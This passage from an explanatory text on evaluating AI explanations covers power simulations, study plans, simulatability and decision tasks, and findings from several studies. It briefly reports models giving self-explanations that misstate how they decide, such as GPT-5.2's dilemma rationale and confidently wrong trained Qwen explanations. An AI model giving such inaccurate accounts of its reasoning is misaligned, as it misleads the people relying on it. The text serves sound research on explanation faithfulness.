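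1. Assume a difference between the systems, and variances for raters and instances, from a pilot or earlier studies.
2. Generate artificial ratings for the planned numbers of raters and explanations.
3. Run the planned test on these ratings.
4. Repeat many times and count how often the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

Power is the share of simulated studies in which the test detects the true difference. The researcher can then try other numbers of raters and explanations, and less favourable variances. Setting the true difference to zero shows whether the test's false alarm rate stays near 5%.

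The plan should also include rules for excluding raters, because exclusions can change the result. Otherwise, researchers could try several minimum working times and keep the one that favours their system. The rules should not depend on whether a rater agrees with the others, and the plan should specify whether new raters will replace those excluded.

For a comparison of two systems on SNLI, the plan might read:

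| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Smallest difference of interest | 10 percentage points in the share of acceptable explanations |
| Sample | 260 randomly chosen sentence pairs, each explained by both systems, with one judgement per explanation |
| Raters | 52 people, who each judge five explanations from each system and never two for the same pair |
| Exclusions | anyone who fails two of three hidden questions with obvious answers; no replacements |
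| Main test | difference in acceptance, from a mixed-effects model for yes/no answers with raters and sentence pairs as random effects, at the 5% level |
| Stopping | no tests until all 52 people have finished |

The paired formula requires 233 pairs when verdicts differ on 30% of inputs, and collecting 260 allows for losing about a tenth of them. The researcher should use a simulation to check that 52 raters are enough if people differ in which system they prefer. The researcher can examine grammar, length or particular kinds of sentence afterwards, but should report those results as exploratory. If the budget covers only 100 pairs, the researcher can use the same simulation to find how large a difference the study could detect, and then decide whether the study is still worth running.

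## Do high ratings mean that an explanation is useful?

Suppose people in the SNLI comparison accept system A's explanations 12 percentage points more often than system B's. The researcher still doesn't know whether A's explanations help anyone do a task better. To find out, the researcher has to give people a task and compare how well they do it with and without the explanations.

### Three tasks

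Researchers mostly use three tasks to test whether an explanation is useful. The first two measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which people predict the output for the input they see, from counterfactual simulation, in which they predict it for a changed version of that input. In the third task, people make a decision with the model's advice.

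The crude model that answers "entailment" whenever two sentences share a noun illustrates all three. An accurate explanation of its answer to the cooking pair is that both sentences contain "man".

1. To predict the output, a person reads the sentence pair and the explanation and guesses what the model answered. The researcher checks the guess against the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.
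2. To predict the output for a changed input, the person first sees the cooking pair, the answer "entailment" and the explanation. The researcher then changes the hypothesis to "Someone is cooking something to eat." "Entailment" is as good an answer as before, but the explanation implies that the model will no longer give it, because the sentences no longer share a noun.
3. To decide whether to accept advice, the person reads the pair, the model's answer and the explanation, and then gives their own answer. The researcher checks this against the correct answer, not the model's.

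### Explanations that give the answer away

The first task is flawed because people can predict the output without understanding the model if the explanation ends with "so the answer is entailment". Researchers call this leakage. Most chains of thought have this problem because they end with the answer. Deleting the last sentence doesn't solve it, since a clear argument for "entailment" also gives the answer away.

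Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point to three earlier studies that tested people on the same instances the explanations were about, so an explanation could reveal the model's answer. Hase and Bansal used two tests that avoid this problem. In their forward test, people studied explanations of some instances and made predictions about others. In their changed-input test, people knew the model's original answer whether or not they saw an explanation, so an explanation that repeated it gave them no advantage.

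People can also do well on these tests without thinking about the model. If the model is right 90% of the time, someone who answers every question correctly will predict 90% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. They also chose the modified inputs so that the model's answer stayed the same half the time, so repeating the original answer was no better than guessing. They required a prediction for every input because, if people could skip some, an explanation that applies to only a few cases could look excellent.

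### Ratings and predictions by 32 students

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models were two small neural networks, now outdated. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The study compared five kinds of explanation and collected 2,166 predictions from the students.

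In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same outputs again. In the changed-input test, they predicted outputs for altered reviews or records, first without and then with explanations of the model's original outputs.

Without explanations, students predicted correctly 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. LIME, a method that lists the most influential words or facts with their weights, raised accuracy on census records by 11 points. A method that showed a similar known case raised accuracy on changed inputs by 10 points. No other improvement was statistically significant. The researchers made 20 such comparisons, so about one would probably have reached significance even if no explanation helped. Students also always predicted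 without explanations first, so practice may account for part of the gains.

The students rated explanations from 1 to 7 by answering "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" A display that combined four methods was among the highest rated, but it raised accuracy by only 4 percentage points on reviews and 0.3 on census records, and neither gain was significant. In the changed-input test, the researchers also checked whether students predicted better when they had rated the explanation higher. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews and between −2.6 and +5.3 for census records (95% confidence intervals).

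These intervals rule out a very strong link, but they still allow a gain of 5 points for each step on the scale, which would make ratings quite informative. Hase and Bansal say that they haven't ruled out an association.

One example from the study shows how a reasonable explanation can fail to help. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. One method's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" made a positive output very likely. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and changing two other words made the output negative. After seeing explanations, students predicted the new output correctly only 7 times out of 13. The word "bittersweet" may well have been enough for a positive output, but students needed to know what would happen without it.

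### Predicting GPT-4's answers

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the changed-input test to free-text explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer "yes" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, but it answered "no".

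For each explanation of an answer to a yes/no question, language models wrote ten related questions. Three Mechanical Turk workers, who had passed a qualifying exam, then judged which answer the explanation implied, if any. Precision is the share of questions with an implied answer to which the model actually gave that answer:

| | Reasoning before the answer | Explanation after the answer |
|---|---|---|
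| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |

Guessing would give a precision of about 50%. As a check, the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect very bad explanations. It doesn't show how much the normal explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without one. For example, a reader who knew only GPT-4's answer that a BLT is hard to find might also have expected "yes" for pork belly.

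People also rated how plausible each explanation was. Across the four explanations of the same answer, plausibility and precision had an average rank correlation of only 0.021. Chen and colleagues argue that noise can't explain this, because different raters' plausibility scores had a correlation of 0.376 with one another. Their argument leaves out the noise in precision, which rests on about six usable questions per explanation. But even if the reliability of precision was only 0.2, correcting for noise in both measures would raise the correlation to just

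0.021 / √(0.376 × 0.2) ≈ 0.08.

Among these explanations, then, the more convincing ones were hardly better guides to what the model would do.

However, readers can wrongly predict a model's answer even when that answer is consistent with its explanation. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that explains an answer by claiming that omnivores can use chopsticks. Readers know that pigs are omnivores, so they expect the model to answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. But if the model wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores, it can answer "no" without contradicting its explanation.

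### Tests with newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing baseline and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions asked, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and the changed version described a patient who differed in one or two respects. If a₀ is the accuracy of predictions without the explanation and a₁ the accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

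G = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

For example, a rise in accuracy from 72% to 80% removes 8 of the 28 percentage points of error, so G is 0.29. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

Most of this benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the replacement still provided 88% to 95% of the gain, depending on the family of the model being explained. They take the remainder as evidence that models have some knowledge of how they make decisions.

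Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five language models that served as predictors into wrong predictions. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Explanations by two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain their behaviour, the new explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. The two studies used different tasks, which may be why their results differ.

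In both studies the predictors were language models, so neither shows whether people benefit. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 volunteers, though the model they predicted was still GPT-4. With explanations, the volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The test used 700 questions, 100 of each of seven types. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 2.6 points, so the gain could easily be chance.

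Some volunteers changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. Language models given the same kind of task improved far more, by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions the volunteers answered, a language model's yes/no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so it is risky to assume that an explanation that helps a language model will also help a person.

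### From predictions to decisions

Outside experiments, people can usually see a model's output and need to decide what to do with it, so they seldom need to predict it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results on a prediction task carry over to decisions. Crowdworkers saw 24 photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The researchers simulated the AI, which was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients.

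In the prediction task, 183 people said what they thought the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 others made their own judgements about the meals. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with each kind of explanation in turn, 19 saw only the answer and 18 had no help.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Prediction task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
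| Decision task: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. The explanations scored equally on the prediction task, but there was a large difference in how well people caught the AI's mistakes with them. In the decision task, most people preferred and trusted the explanations that made mistakes harder to catch. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and follow the AI's advice. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

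The similar meals were not better overall, though. Explanations of either kind raised accuracy from 68% with the answer alone to 74%, about what the AI achieved by itself. The advantage of similar meals depended on how often the AI was wrong. Taking the table's figures at face value, ingredient lists would lead to more correct decisions if the AI were right more than about 83% of the time, because people would have fewer mistakes to catch. However, the difference between 78% and 81% was not statistically significant.

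Ratings and performance are sometimes correlated. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), 286 people answered questions about short texts with advice from a simulated assistant. People who rated the assistant higher for explainability on a questionnaire also performed better (p = 0.01), but with 286 people, a correlation of only about 0.15 is enough for that p-value. Participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question and filled in the questionnaire at the end, so some may have rated the explanations highly because they knew they had done well.

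### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

To decide whether to accept advice, people need to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old models. In the main experiment on length, 179 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that it was correct. The explanations came in three lengths. The shortest were single sentences such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and the longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

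Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. People's average AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference between the two. The models' internal probabilities, which people couldn't see, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78.

Wording that matched those internal probabilities, such as "I am not sure" when the model's own estimate was low, did help people recognise doubtful answers. Their answers to the multiple-choice questions still didn't improve, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better one. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. People who could have consulted an expert might have benefited more from the warning.

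### Good performance with a false explanation

Even a clear improvement in decisions doesn't show that an explanation is true to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional heat map that colours random words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Suppose the model answers 70 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. A user who always follows it gets 70 right, but one who has noticed the pattern can get all 100 right by reversing the answer whenever punctuation is coloured, even though the colours contain no information about which words the model used.

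The same map could also make a forward test unreliable if the test shows people the explanation of the output they have to predict. The colours show whether the original answer was right, so anyone who knows the correct answers could predict every output, including the mistakes, even if the test balanced right and wrong outputs. A changed-input test would probably expose the problem, because the colours don't show how the model will respond to a new sentence.

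Testing readers on changed inputs can still fail to expose a false explanation if the researcher chooses the changes badly. Suppose someone explains the crude model's answer to the cooking pair by saying that both sentences mention a person. Readers would correctly predict that changing "man" to "dog" in the hypothesis makes the model stop answering "entailment". They would predict wrongly only if the researcher changed "man" to "chef", which still refers to a person but isn't a noun that both sentences share.

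### What ratings and tasks cost

Ratings cost less to collect than predictions or decisions. In the GPT-3 study, judging whether an explanation was acceptable took seven or eight seconds, which costs about 3 cents at $15 an hour. Buçinca and colleagues paid the equivalent of about 8 cents per prediction and 21 cents per decision.

| Measure | Payment per answer | What the researcher has to prepare |
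|---|---|---|
| Rating | 3 cents | the explanations and a clear question |
| Prediction | 8 cents | the model's outputs, including those for changed inputs |
| Decision | 21 cents | correct answers, some wrong advice and a realistic task |

Task-based tests also need a comparison without explanations, and useful gains may be small. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% with 80% power takes about 1,470 independent answers with explanations and as many without. At Buçinca and colleagues' rates, that would cost about $240 for predictions and $610 for decisions. If the decisions were diagnoses that each took a doctor five minutes, at $150 an hour, they would cost almost $37,000. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that realistic tests are expensive and could slow research down.

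Ratings are enough when the researcher wants to know people's opinions, for example whether language students find an explanation clear. They can also weed out ungrammatical or irrelevant explanations before a more expensive test. If a developer claims that explanations help users anticipate a model's mistakes, researchers should ask people to predict its outputs on changed inputs. To test a claim that explanations lead to better decisions, researchers need participants like those who will make the decisions, and should include cases where the model's advice is wrong.
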